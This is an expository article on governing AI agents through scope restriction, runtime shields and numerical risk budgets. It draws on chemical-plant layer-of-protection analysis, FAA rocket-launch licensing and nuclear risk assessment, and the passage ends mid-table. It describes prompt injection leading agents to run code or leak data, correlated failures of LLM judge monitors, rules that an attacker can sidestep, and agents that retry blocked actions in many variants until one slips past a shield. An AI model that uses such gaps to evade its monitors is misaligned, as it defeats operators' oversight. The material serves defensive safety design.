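# Layered governance of AI agents by scope restriction, shielding and risk budgets

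## The three layers and how their failure rates combine

Layered governance uses three layers to control AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by choosing their own actions, such as running code, calling tools or sending messages. Scope restriction limits in advance what the agent can do. Shielding uses a separate component to check each action before it takes effect. Under a risk budget, the operator deploys the agent only if the estimated risk of a stated harm stays under a stated limit. The design comes from safety engineering, where rocket ranges, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have used versions of it for decades.

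Most present agents consist of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with access to software tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how these tools make attacks and errors more harmful. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email that the system processes. The instruction may cause a chatbot to write a misleading paragraph, but it can cause an agent to run unauthorised code or send private data to a stranger. A small error early in a long task can also grow into a serious one by the end. Checking the finished answer is too late to prevent these harms.

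### The layers in one example

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its billing software. The agent can edit files, run code and reach a network, and an employee has asked it to fix a failing test.

*Scope restriction* means limiting in advance which actions, tools, data and environments an agent can use. Here the company might give the agent a copy of one code folder and a network connection that reaches only a single server of approved software packages, but no password for the live customer database. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the access its task requires. The layer works only if something other than the agent enforces the boundary. The agent can disregard an instruction to leave the database alone, but a missing password or a firewall rule blocks it whatever it attempts, at least until someone finds a flaw in the firewall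 or leaves a password in the code folder.

A *shield* is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action at runtime and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. It has to work before the action runs because an agent can delete a company's live database or publish a secret credential in a single call, as Yang notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). A shield needs a definition of harm that it can apply in a fraction of a second, such as "Block any command that deletes files outside the working folder." "Do not damage the business" is too vague. Even with the more specific rule, an agent could still empty a customer table by running a script that the rule permits.

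The shield also needs a safe default, which is the action it takes when it blocks something, such as stopping or asking a person. This is easy in some settings. Britain's Health and Safety Executive distinguishes passive protective actions in industrial plants, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as supplying emergency cooling, which depend heavily on utilities that can fail. A similar distinction applies to software. Refusing to delete a file leaves everything as it was, but halting an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable. The safe default is then to undo the move, which can also fail.

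A *risk budget* is the largest estimated probability, or expected amount, of a stated harm that an operator or regulator accepts over a stated period or number of uses. The company might accept 0.001 destructive losses of customer records a year, or one in a thousand years of operation. It then compares this figure with a credible estimate of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after it has counted all its safeguards. The estimate needs a unit, because a small risk per action can become a large risk per year. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, or 730,000 a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss, the expected number of losses is 0.73 a year, or 73 for a hundred copies of the agent. A figure "per deployment" is usable only if it comes with the length of the deployment and the number of copies running.

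### Layer-of-protection analysis

In safety engineering, *defence in depth* means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent and harm requires all ten to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the techniques all fail in the same conditions, the chance of harm is still one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

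The process industries (refineries, chemical works, fuel depots) turned this idea into bookkeeping. Two international standards set the terms: IEC 61508, on safety functions that electronics and software perform, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants. Under them engineers commonly use *layer-of-protection analysis*, or LOPA. The analyst picks an initiating event, such as a level gauge that sticks while a petrol tank is filling, and estimates how many times a year it happens. For each protective layer the analyst then estimates the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the layer fails when the event calls on it. The frequency of the accident is the product:

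accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

*PFD* stands for probability of failure on demand. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) gives typical values, including 1 in 100 for a control loop and 1 in 10 for an operator's response to an alarm. If the gauge sticks once in ten years and is backed up by an alarm and an automatic shut-off with these failure probabilities, the tank overflows about once in ten thousand years.

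The calculation also runs backwards, from the budget to the safeguard. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required probability of failure as h / d, the hazard rate divided by the rate of demands. Suppose the billing agent attempts something destructive ten times a year, through error or because an attacker has misled it. With a budget of 0.001 losses a year, the safeguards together may miss at most 1 attempt in 10,000. IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four *safety integrity levels*, which itemis, a software vendor, sets out in its glossary:

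| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The company's target is at the strict end of level 3, but these bands do not apply directly to AI agents. HSE explains that they cover safety functions that face a demand no more than once a year. Above that rate, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. The ten attempts a year in the example exceed that limit, so the figure is only a miss rate per attempt and does not certify a safety level.

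A deeper difficulty is that the numbers describe random hardware faults. According to itemis, faults in a specification or in software do not lend themselves to a meaningful probability, so the standard adds requirements on how engineers develop the system. Most possible faults in an agent's shield are of this kind. A valve wears out at a measurable rate, but a shield with a missing rule fails every time it receives an action the rule would have covered. Its miss rate therefore depends on which actions arrive, and an attacker can choose them.

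Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) has strict rules on what counts as a layer. The British fuel industry learned them after a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed for about 26 minutes in December 2005 and the vapour cloud exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), the guidance that followed, required every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time without help from another layer, so an alarm with no arrangement for closing a valve does not count. Auditability means that someone keeps testing the layer to confirm that it still works.

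Independence is the hardest condition to meet. In the simplest form of the analysis, a layer gets no separate credit if it shares a sensor, a valve or a human operator with another layer or with the initiating event. For example, if the accident starts with a stuck gauge, an alarm that reads from the same gauge gets no credit. A more detailed form accepts "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to work through the ways each element can fail. IEC 61511 requires an assessment showing that common-cause failures are unlikely enough, compared with the reliability that the layers need.

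Companies made this mistake even when they had the guidance. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what regulators found when they reviewed analyses submitted by fuel sites. In one analysis, one operator read the tank level from the gauge and a second confirmed it by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get a combined rate of one in a million. The reviewers objected that two people who work together at the same site depend on each other, so the second check may lower the error rate only slightly or not at all. The 1 in 1,000 figure was also unjustified, because it came from a generic table of unknown origin.

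Each of these mistakes has a version in the billing example. If the shield runs on the machine whose files the agent can edit, one bad edit can cause the harm and disable the protection against it. If a monitor works only from the agent's own summary of what it did, that summary is the equivalent of the stuck gauge. Attackers make the problem worse by deliberately looking for shared weaknesses. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends the industrial method to cyberattacks. A plant's control system and its safety system can both fail physically or through an attack, so the analyst has to include both routes when calculating their joint failure probability.

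### When the layers share a cause

Return to the billing agent and its ten destructive attempts a year. Suppose that a scope restriction and a shield each miss 1 attempt in 100. If they fail independently, both miss together 1 time in 10,000, and the company can expect

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 losses a year,

which just meets its budget.

Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a stolen administrator password. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and the usual way to treat it is the beta-factor model. The model splits each layer's failure rate p into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. Both layers fail when the shared cause strikes or when the two separate failures happen to coincide:

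joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

Ten attempts a year then give about 0.011 losses a year, eleven times both the independent figure and the budget. Almost all of these losses come from the shared term. Adding another layer of the same quality, open to the same shared cause, would only reduce the joint miss rate from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. If the three layers were independent, the extra one would cut the rate a hundredfold. Effort is better spent here on removing the common cause, even if that makes no individual layer more reliable.

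The value of β for AI agents' safeguards has to be measured, and Yang reports one of the few measurements. Yang tested a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four "judges", language models that give a verdict on each action, on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which deserved blocking. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1.4%, and in the test both missed 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent failures would mean that both missed 1.1%. Both actually missed 5.2%, so when one judge let a dangerous action through, the other did too about half the time. The beta-factor formula then gives a β of roughly 0.46. If the billing agent's two layers had the same β, the expected losses would be about 0.046 a year.

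The same experiment gives a reason to distrust a safeguard's accuracy when it is measured alone. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through. The results also depended on how Yang counted escalations. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as catches or misses. The safe default matters here too, because escalation is a protective layer only where a person is there to answer.

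The good result for rules plus a judge deserves some caution. Developers had used one of the three sets of examples to tune the rule layer, and had added rules after another set exposed gaps. On the remaining set, which came from outside sources, the rule layer missed 52.9%. The test also included no attacker who adapted to the defences, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The data don't settle why the judges fail together, though for an operator who has to budget for joint failures, the reason matters less than the rate. Some actions may be hard for all the judges, but the share of the coupling that difficulty explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method of calculation.

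AI checkers may also become more likely to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites measurements across many pairs of models showing that errors grew more correlated as capability rose, and that a model acting as judge favoured models that resembled it. Dung and Mai reach a similar view about the techniques developers use to make the models themselves safe, though tentatively and by reasoning rather than experiment. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them and concluded that many of the conditions could defeat several techniques.

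Multiplying failure rates also assumes that each layer alone could have stopped the harm. If a shield that blocks deletions fails, a firewall that only keeps data from leaving cannot stop the deletion. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to three layers around an AI agent, to illustrate its method and not to certify any real system. If the layers fail independently and any one of them could prevent the harm, protection fails only when all three do, which happens 4 times in 10,000, but if safety requires all three to succeed, it fails about one time in five.

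### How much risk to accept

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk leaves open what the limit should be. For accidents that can kill many people at once, regulators and engineers often use an *F–N curve*. It plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N, and the accepted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. A common form of the limit is

F · N^α ≤ k

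where k fixes how strict the limit is overall and α fixes how fast it tightens. The British fuel-storage guidance quotes one such point for a whole industrial site: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Draw a line through that point with α = 1, and the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. With α = 2, which expresses a stronger aversion to large disasters, it is 1 in 500,000. N need not count deaths. For the billing agent it could count the customers whose records are lost.

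The curve is hard to apply at the scale that worries many people who study AI. Extended to five billion deaths, the α = 1 line would permit one event in 500 billion years. No test could confirm that an AI agent meets such a figure. An analyst could reach it only by multiplying many small numbers, and unnoticed common causes of failure produce the largest errors in that kind of calculation.

In British practice, an operator that stays under the limit must still reduce the risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). This means that further reduction would be impracticable or its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. For example, the Process Safety Leadership Group applies this duty to a single fuel-tank scenario that could kill between 11 and 50 people at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. It treats the risk as "broadly acceptable" at less than 1 in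 10 million a year.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends the ALARP principle for advanced AI. It notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity side of the risk calculation looks infinite, and it suggests that ALARP eases this problem. It is hard to see how ALARP could do so alone. The principle weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it averts, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. An operator would have to keep spending forever or never deploy, unless someone first put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a probability below which it no longer counts. Making that choice means setting a risk budget, which ALARP cannot do.

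Few proposals for AI agents contain all three layers in full, and the risk budget is the one most often missing or incomplete. Feakins and colleagues looked at safety cases for advanced AI (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and found that the vast majority of the analysis is qualitative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists setting criteria for acceptable risk among the field's unsolved problems. AI developers' frontier safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards. Feakins and colleagues compare these thresholds with safety integrity levels, but the likeness is loose because an integrity level specifies how much risk a safeguard must remove, not when safeguards are required.

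Different fields therefore rely mainly on different layers. Launch licensing sets numerical limits on the risk to the public and supports them with scope restriction and shielding. The permission systems in today's agents rely mainly on scope restriction, control engineering on the shield, and AI developers' frameworks on the decision to deploy.

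## Rocket launch licensing, which uses all three layers

A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a commercial rocket from the United States. The safety rules are in Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 450, which merged four older rules, has covered all launch and reentry licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Part 450 combines all three layers. For scope restriction, the operator plans a flight path and keeps people out of places where debris is likely to fall. The shield is a flight safety system that ends the flight if the rocket crosses a limit, usually by destroying the rocket or cutting its engines. The risk budget caps expected harm to the public, and the operator may launch only if the calculated risk is within that cap.

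### The caps on risk

The government's online edition of the rules, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, gives these caps for each launch:

| Who or what is at risk | Measure | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 |
| Workers at neighbouring operations, as a group | Expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
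| Any one worker at a neighbouring operation | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| An aircraft | Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. The collective figures add up the risks from falling debris, toxic releases and blast waves that do harm at a distance, for instance by breaking windows. For an orbital launch, they cover the flight from liftoff to orbit. The operator counts reentry risk separately, against caps of the same size. In a 2016 rule, the FAA gave launch and reentry each what it called "a separate risk budget".

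The collective cap limits expected casualties, so it doesn't distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person from a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring a thousand. Both come to 0.0001 expected casualties. Part 450 therefore adds a test for high-consequence events, based on how much harm a failure would do if it happened.

### Hazard areas and flight limits

Before a launch, the operator works out which regions of land, sea and air it must survey, control, evacuate or warn people about. These regions must have a 97% probability of containing the debris from a normal flight, such as a spent booster. They must also include any land where a possible failure would push an individual's risk above the cap.

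The simplest protection is physical containment. A small rocket qualifies if it carries too little energy for any hazard to reach beyond a cleared area. No system then has to detect and respond to a fault. In the billing example, the nearest equivalent is an agent that has no password for the live customer database.

A rocket powerful enough to reach orbit can usually also reach a town, so its operator needs a way to end the flight early. The operator sets *flight safety limits*, which define when the flight has to end. The flight safety system must abort the flight if valid tracking data show that the rocket has crossed a limit. If further flight might cross a limit, the system must also abort when the tracking data become invalid or when the rocket approaches a condition that could disable the abort system. A shield for an AI agent could follow the same rule, halting the agent if the shield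 could no longer monitor its actions or if the agent started changing the machine on which the shield ran.

Aborting a flight can also do harm, because it produces debris. The limits must not trigger an abort that would put the public at greater collective risk than letting the rocket continue. They must also allow for the delay before the system activates. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers 6 kilometres in a three-second delay, so the limit must leave at least that much room.

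### Computing expected casualties

In its simplest form, the calculation for debris is a sum over failure modes i and areas on the ground j:

expected casualties = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × qᵢⱼ × Aᵢ × dⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the failure, qᵢⱼ is the chance that its debris lands in area j, and dⱼ is the number of people per square kilometre there. Aᵢ is the *casualty area*, the total area of ground where the debris would kill or seriously injure anyone present.

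The following figures are invented. A rocket has a 4% chance of losing thrust while on course and a 1% chance of turning towards a town. Its debris has a casualty area of 0.005 square kilometres. The nearby coast has 20 people per square kilometre and the town has 2,000. The flight safety system works 999 times in 1,000.

| Event | Probability | Chance debris lands there | Casualty area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
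|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust fails, debris hits coast | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.00004 |
| Rocket turns, abort works, debris hits coast | 0.01 × 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.00001 |
| Rocket turns, abort fails, debris hits town | 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 2,000 | 0.00002 |
| Total | | | | | 0.00007 |

The total is within the cap of 0.0001. Without the abort system, the turn towards the town would by itself contribute 0.02 expected casualties, 200 times the cap.

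A real analysis has many more terms, because the operator has to model how fragments fall through the wind, where people are at launch, and how well buildings and vehicles protect them. The application must list the risk to at least the top ten population centres and identify which failure, hazard and phase of flight contribute most to the risk. The method's results must also agree with past mishaps, tests or other valid benchmarks, or err on the side of caution.

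### When a rocket needs an abort system, and how much it counts

The test for high-consequence events uses *conditional expected casualties*, the number of casualties expected if a particular failure has happened. For the turn towards the town, this is 0.2 × 0.005 × 2,000 = 2. The calculation leaves out the 1% chance of the turn, so an operator who underestimates that chance still gets the right answer about whether the rocket needs protection.

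Part 450 offers three ways to pass the test. The operator can use flight abort, show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties in uncontrolled areas, or convince the FAA that the vehicle has a sufficient record of reliability. A new rocket has no such record, so it needs an abort system if a reasonably foreseeable failure could cause casualties above the 0.001 limit.

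The required reliability of that system depends on the possible harm. Above 0.01 conditional expected casualties, the operator needs what the Federal Register (2025) calls a "Highly Reliable Flight Safety System". The onboard part and any ground part must each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this through whole-system tests alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, so the rule accepts a combination of design, analysis and testing. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a "Reduced Reliability" system is enough. It has no fixed numerical target, but its design must ensure that no credible fault increases the risk to the public.

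The operator has to calculate the risk both with the abort system working and with it failing, as in the last two rows of the example, rather than apply a standard discount for having one. If the system in the example worked only 99% of the time, the final row would rise to 0.0002 and the launch would exceed its budget. If 2% of the faults that turned the rocket also disabled the abort system, that row would be 0.0004, again over budget, however well the system performed in separate tests.

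### Failure rates for new rockets

The sum is only as accurate as its failure probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for a new vehicle. If a rocket has flown fewer than twice, the operator must account for every previous flight of other developers' vehicles built and launched in similar circumstances. Once the rocket has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own results in a statistically valid way. Draft guidance in the FAA's *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) gives an example of how to do this.

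A rocket's first few flights give only a rough estimate of its failure rate. If it has failed once in three flights, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Operators therefore still need other evidence when they divide the total probability among failure modes and phases of flight. Part 450 requires them to consider comparable vehicles and allows them to use their own tests and the development team's experience.

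The definition of failure includes an anomaly that could have sent debris outside the normal flight path, even if no debris fell there. After each flight, the operator must compare the data with its earlier assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. A developer of AI agents could likewise count near misses as failures and check each release's logs against the risk estimate before the next release. Choosing comparable systems would be harder, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

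### Starship's failures

A safety system can activate without achieving its purpose. This happened on the first integrated flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023. The rocket lost control, the flight safety system issued its destruct command and the explosive charges fired, but the vehicle stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up. The FAA's corrective actions included further analysis and testing of that system. If reliability were measured only by whether the charges fired, this flight would have counted as a success. The same mistake with an agent's shield would be to count a "stop" command as a success while a process that the agent had already started was still deleting files.

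In 2025 two more Starships exploded and scattered debris over the Caribbean. According to ProPublica's *Amid Crowded Skies, FAA Kills Rule Aimed at Regulating Space Junk*, the FAA later warned airlines that launches could "significantly reduce safety" and that pilots should prepare for debris from catastrophic failures. The risk budget limits expected casualties, and a rocket can fail over the sea without injuring anyone, so the explosions don't show that either launch exceeded its budget.

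The lack of deaths doesn't show the estimates are right either. The FAA authorised a record 204 launches, reentries and other commercial space operations in fiscal year 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches* (2026). If each had used its full budget of 0.0001 expected casualties, the total would have been about 0.02. Even if the real risk were ten times the cap, a year without casualties would be the most likely result.

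Some of the danger also falls outside the launch budget. A rocket's upper stage can stay in orbit for years and then come down in an unpredictable place. In 2023 the FAA proposed that companies remove these stages within 25 years of launch, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2026 after companies objected to the cost, among other things. ProPublica cites research by Ewan Wright and colleagues that found a 20% to 29% chance of debris from a reentering rocket killing at least one bystander in the next decade. At the full cap, 204 operations a year would add up to about 0.2 expected casualties over ten years. The two figures cover different sets of rockets, but they suggest that a budget can leave out as much risk as it covers.

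### Pressure to loosen the rules

The FAA is revising Part 450, largely to make licensing faster. Most of the complaints in the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) concern slow and opaque reviews, but some proposals would affect the risk estimate. The committee, whose members come from industry and government, asks the FAA to keep reviewing its risk thresholds and to regulate only as far as safety requires. It also wants operators to account only for "reasonably likely" sources of uncertainty, whereas the current rule covers all known sources.

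Another proposal concerns how far one layer can substitute for another. Part 450 requires testing and documentation for "safety critical" systems. The committee would narrow that term to exclude systems if flight termination would deal with their failure. It argues that the extra testing and documentation bring no material benefit to public safety, and that the FAA has no authority to ensure that a mission succeeds.

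This argument requires a nearly perfect abort system. In the invented example, if lighter checks on the steering doubled the chance of a turn towards the town from 1% to 2%, expected casualties would rise from 0.00007 to 0.0001. That would use up the whole budget, even though the abort system was as reliable as before. The operator would notice only if its estimate reflected the higher failure rate, and for a new rocket that estimate is based largely on other vehicles' flights.

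In October 2026 the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, announced five proposed rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* describes one under which operators who use physical containment would set their hazard areas from the vehicle's energy and skip the FAA's existing hazard-area analysis. This looks like a reasonable simplification, since a rocket that cannot reach anyone needs less modelling of where it might go.

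Three more proposals followed on 5 November. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that one would let operators disable and reactivate the abort system during certain phases of a mission. Another would clarify when they must abort, and the third would let them account for a spacecraft breaking apart when they assess the danger of an uncontrolled reentry. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says that comments are due on 9 December and that the FAA plans a larger overhaul in 2027. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Wiley mentions a change to the casualty caps. A rule can still become looser under the same caps if operators may leave more out of the calculation or switch off the shield for longer.

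### How far the precedent fits AI agents

Launch licensing connects the layers in a way that would be useful for AI agents. The budget and the possible harm determine how reliable the shield must be, and the shield's chance of failure goes back into the risk estimate. The FAA has to accept the method, so the company cannot approve its own calculation. Flight limits depend on quantities a tracking system can measure, such as position and speed. Some limits on agents are equally clear, such as a list of the network addresses an agent may contact.

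Like the billing agent's risk per action, a budget per launch doesn't limit the yearly total. The Department of Transportation expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If each used its full budget, the total would be one expected casualty a year. AI agents can run far more often than rockets, so an agent's operator would need a second cap on the total. Anything the agent left running after its task ended would be like an abandoned upper stage, and the operator would have to count that too.

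The casualty calculation is harder to transfer to AI agents. Engineers know the physics of falling debris and can estimate how many people live beneath a flight path. A leaked password has no comparable casualty area, because the damage depends on who finds it and what they do with it. The harm from a rocket is also mostly local and ends soon after the debris lands, but an agent can send data or code to other machines, and the damage can keep growing after the shield has stopped the agent.

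Unlike a rocket, an AI agent can also adapt to its limits. When a shield blocks an action, the agent may look for another way to finish its task, even if nobody has told it to evade the shield. Suppose the shield misses 1 harmful action in 1,000 and the agent tries 500 variants. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%. The same 0.999 reliability gives much stronger protection in a rocket's flight safety system, which normally has to work only once per flight.

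## Nuclear power's numerical safety goals and its accident record

Rocket launches have injured too few bystanders to test the FAA's risk calculations. Nuclear power has a longer and worse record, so its risk estimates can be compared with what happened. Since the 1970s, engineers have calculated how often a reactor core can be expected to melt. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 *reactor-years* (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and several cores had melted.

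### Operating limits and automatic shutdown

American nuclear plants restrict scope through *technical specifications*, the part of the operating licence that sets the conditions under which the reactor may run. They cover the highest permitted temperatures and pressures, the equipment that must work and how often staff must test it. If one of two emergency diesel generators breaks down, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it before having to start shutting down the reactor. An agent's permissions could similarly shrink whenever its monitor is out of service. Many of the plant's limits depend on staff obeying them, so they are weaker than a restriction such as withholding a password from an agent.

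The reactor protection system serves as the shield. When readings from enough of its sensors pass a fixed limit (two out of four in many designs), it drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core without waiting for an operator. The system failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. The shutdown signal arrived, but the two redundant circuit breakers that should have released the rods both stuck because of the same poor maintenance. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

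Stopping the chain reaction is not enough to make the reactor safe, because the fuel goes on producing heat that has to be removed for days. Immediately after shutdown, the heat is about 6% of full power, or more than 140 megawatts for a reactor that produces 2,400 megawatts of heat. The safe default therefore needs working pumps, electricity and water.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

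*Probabilistic risk assessment*, or PRA, identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. A National Academies appendix on the method divides assessments of ordinary water-cooled reactors into three levels, which cover core damage, the release of radioactive material and harm outside the plant.

The analyst starts with an *initiating event*, such as the loss of outside power. An *event tree* follows what could happen next, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It then needs diesel generators to run its pumps. If the generators fail, a steam-driven pump has to keep the core covered until power returns.

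A *fault tree* supplies the probability for each branch. It begins with a failure, here "no diesel power", and works back to the combinations of faults that would cause it. If two generators each fail 2% of the time, both fail independently with a probability of 0.0004. Contaminated fuel could also stop both, say with a probability of 0.0006. Together these routes give 0.001. If the steam-driven pump fails 5% of the time, the frequency of core damage through this sequence is

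0.05 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000025 a year,

or once in 400,000 years.

The analyst repeats this for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and many other events, then adds the frequencies to get the *core damage frequency*, the main result of a Level 1 assessment. In Level 2, the analyst considers whether the containment, the strong shell around the reactor, will hold. If the core damage frequency is 1 in 50,000 a year and the containment fails early in one such accident out of 20, the *large early release frequency* is 1 in a million a year. "Early" means before people nearby have had time to evacuate. In Level 3, the analyst uses the weather and the surrounding population to estimate doses and deaths from the release, much like the casualty calculation for a rocket.

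Analysts usually express each frequency as a probability distribution, which reflects uncertainty about the accident sequences on their list. A sequence that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, however likely it is.

### From the Reactor Safety Study to working targets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. A review committee later criticised how it handled uncertainty, and the NRC responded that it no longer regarded the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable (quoted in Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

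That statement came in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, and its ranking of the dangers proved more accurate than its estimates of total risk.

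After the accident, the NRC began to write numerical goals. Its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, drafted a trial set in 1980. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 a year for large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency was much lower, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, so it also proposed a limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted.

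The final policy of 1986 sets two goals for the risk of death among people near a plant. For an average person within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Industry guidance for newer reactor types converts these goals into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

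A plant needs a Level 3 assessment to check those goals directly, so the NRC looked for simpler substitutes:

| Year | Measure | Guideline per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Large release | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1990 | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1997 | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 |

The NRC stopped trying to define a "large release" in 1993. Its staff had found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent. In practice, the NRC came to use the two later figures. If a plant exceeds either one, the NRC expects its operator to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same. The commissioners declined to add these figures to the policy statement, which has not changed since 1986.

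The goals leave out contaminated land. NRC staff raised the subject in 2000 and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the commissioners added no goal for it. Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so a limit on prompt deaths would barely reflect the harm. A risk budget for the billing agent would have the same gap if it counted destroyed customer records but not leaked ones.

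### The British levels and the argument over who sets them

Britain uses an upper and a lower risk level. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988, the Health and Safety Executive treated a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Operators must reduce a risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the same pair of figures to the risk that accidents at a site pose to any one person outside it. Its levels for accidents that kill 100 people or more are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

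The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. Ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. They told Parliament that an independent panel would review the tolerability framework. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a legal commentary, raises the concern that the reforms might weaken regulators' independence.

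There is a good case for elected ministers choosing the acceptable level of risk, since it is a judgement about what the public should put up with. Estimating whether a plant meets that level is a technical task, and a government that wants plants built quickly has a reason to prefer low risk estimates. AI developers often both choose the level and make the estimate, which puts them in a more awkward position.

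### How many cores have melted

Manufacturers claim very low accident rates for new designs. Raju lists core damage frequencies of about 1 in 1.4 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR, 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. He compares these with accidents at eight commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The eight are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany.

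Other estimates differ. Rose and Sweeting estimate one core-melt accident in 3,704 reactor-years, which corresponds to about four accidents. The physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, counts severe accidents at five reactors in close to 15,000 reactor-years. The last column below gives a standard 95% confidence interval for each count, assuming the accidents were independent.

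| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 1,906 | 970 to 4,400 |
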